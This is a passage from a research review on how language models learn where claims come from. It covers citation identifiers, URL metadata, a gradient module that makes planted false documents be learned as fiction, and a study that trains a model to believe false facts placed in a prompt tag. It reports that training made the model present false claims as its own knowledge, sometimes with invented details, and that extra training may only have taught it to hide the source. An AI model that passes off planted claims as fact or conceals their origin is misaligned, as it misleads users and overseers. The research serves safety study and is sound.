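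Citation accuracy depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. If it appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could answer questions about the facts but was poor at citing the right document. When it appeared after every sentence, and the model was tested on documents it hadn't practised citing, its first choice of citation was right for 47.3% of its correct answers. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80%. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

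Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single identifier becomes attached to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. A notice at the top of a false document might fail for the same reason. If so, a rejection should work better next to the claim it rejects. Their experiment can't confirm this because it concerned where facts came from, not whether they were true.

Later projects used real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Wikipedia, web pages and research papers. They compared appending an identifier to each document with generating new text that restates the document's facts in different forms and combinations.

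Other researchers put a page's web address before its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that this made training more efficient for models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly because it groups documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without them did after 100 billion. Labels giving a document's topic or educational quality did not speed up training. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

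These studies measured how efficiently models learn and how well they perform. A web address could help a model tell a newspaper from a joke site, but every sentence on a page has the same address, so it can't help the model tell a journalist's own claims from those of the people quoted.

### Changing the update instead of the document

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) leaves the training documents unlabelled and changes what the model learns from them. Each training step produces a gradient, a set of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to predict the text better. Penman's Goggles module adds a correction to the gradient so that the model learns the document's claims as fiction. The module is used only during training.

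Penman trained the module using about 40,000 generated documents on 4,000 subjects, together with some existing collections:

1. A teacher, the original Qwen3-8B model, answers questions about a false claim. Its prompt says that the claim is fictional and gives the real facts.
2. A student, the same model with a small set of trainable parameters added, learns from plain documents that present the claim as true. The module edits its gradients.
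3. The student answers the same questions without being told that anything is fictional.
4. Penman adjusts the module to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

The module's own loss has two parts:

*loss = difference from the teacher on the planted claims + difference from the original model on unrelated questions*

Both differences compare the probabilities the models assign to possible next words. The second part makes the student less likely to call everything fictional. Penman then froze the module and used it to train new students on documents the module had never processed.

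The table shows how often, in percent, the resulting models treated the planted content as false. One set of documents contains the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another describes an invented dentist. The other two cover 24 invented novelists and 50 invented subjects from different fields.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
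|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with notices that they are false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, "planted by Redwood Research" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

Under the strict scoring, a model that invented opening hours for the dentist counted as accepting the claim, even if it never said the dentist was real. Notices at the start and end of the documents had little effect, consistent with Slocum and colleagues' results on plausible claims. The paper's headline figure for Goggles, about 91%, averages both versions of the module. The "fictional" version alone averages 88%.

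In-context distillation did at least as well as the "fictional" version on the two sets where Penman tried it. In this method, the student learns from the documents while also learning to copy the teacher's answers to questions about them. The method therefore needs new questions and answers for every subject, about 1,000 questions for the 74 subjects in the last two columns. The main advantage of Goggles is that it can be reused.

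The second version of the module taught the model that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had planted the documents as a test. The model almost always said this when asked whether something was real, but much less often when correcting an ordinary factual error. It mentioned Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected the planted content about the dentist, and in 10% of those that rejected the content about Sheeran, where the questions were more varied. It never mentioned Redwood in reply to neutral questions.

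Penman takes this as a sign that the model learned the documents' origin as a fact, not as a phrase to repeat. But the model probably learned some of this restraint from its training examples. When the false claim was about a real person or thing, the teacher answered neutral questions without raising the claim. The model's scores on two general benchmarks didn't change measurably. The "fictional" version had almost no effect on its knowledge of real facts related to the planted claims, and the Redwood version had a slight effect.

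No one yet knows whether the method works on larger models, or when training changes all of a model's parameters. Each module took about 190 hours of computing time on high-end chips and works for one label and one model. A module can also fail when training uses smaller steps than it was built for, although the Sheeran and dentist runs succeeded with steps a tenth of that size.

For texts like the Mill Street essay, the bigger limitation is that the module applies one label to a whole document, and someone has to choose that label first. Marking the essay as fictional would train the model to discount the author's claims as well as Orr's. A version for reported views would need to vary its treatment by sentence, perhaps with a teacher that is given the source of each claim.

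### Claims that depend on the prompt

Another project takes the opposite approach and teaches a model to stop attributing a claim to its source. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that safety researchers would not have to train a new model for every false belief they want to study. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen.

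The main measure is how often the model acts on a fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

By this measure, an answer that begins "the provided facts state" is a failure, even though it tells the reader where the claim came from. The original model's low score therefore partly reflects good attribution, because when it went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Training taught the model to present the same claim as its own knowledge, sometimes with invented supporting details.

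The belief was usually weaker than one implanted by training on documents about a single fact, especially when a user pushed back twice. But the model's activations suggest that it had stopped treating the facts as false. Sutradhar and Roger translated the activations into words and counted terms such as "wrong" and "incorrect". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but after training they appeared about as often as they did for a true fact. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate on some tests, but the researchers note that this may only have taught it to hide the source.

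The tagged training did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The researchers tested this by asking about various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river. The model still did well, while models trained on a single false fact lost much of this ability.

The tag could also keep a false claim out of the model's other answers. At the learning rate the researchers chose, which sets the size of each training step, the model's belief in the false facts stayed at its original level without the tag. At two and four times that rate, the model came to believe them even without the tag. A model can therefore learn from a document that asserts a claim without asserting it elsewhere, but this depends on how the model is trained. It may also depend on repetition, because the main training run used at most about 500 documents per fact, far fewer than the 40,000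 that carried notices in the 2025 experiments.
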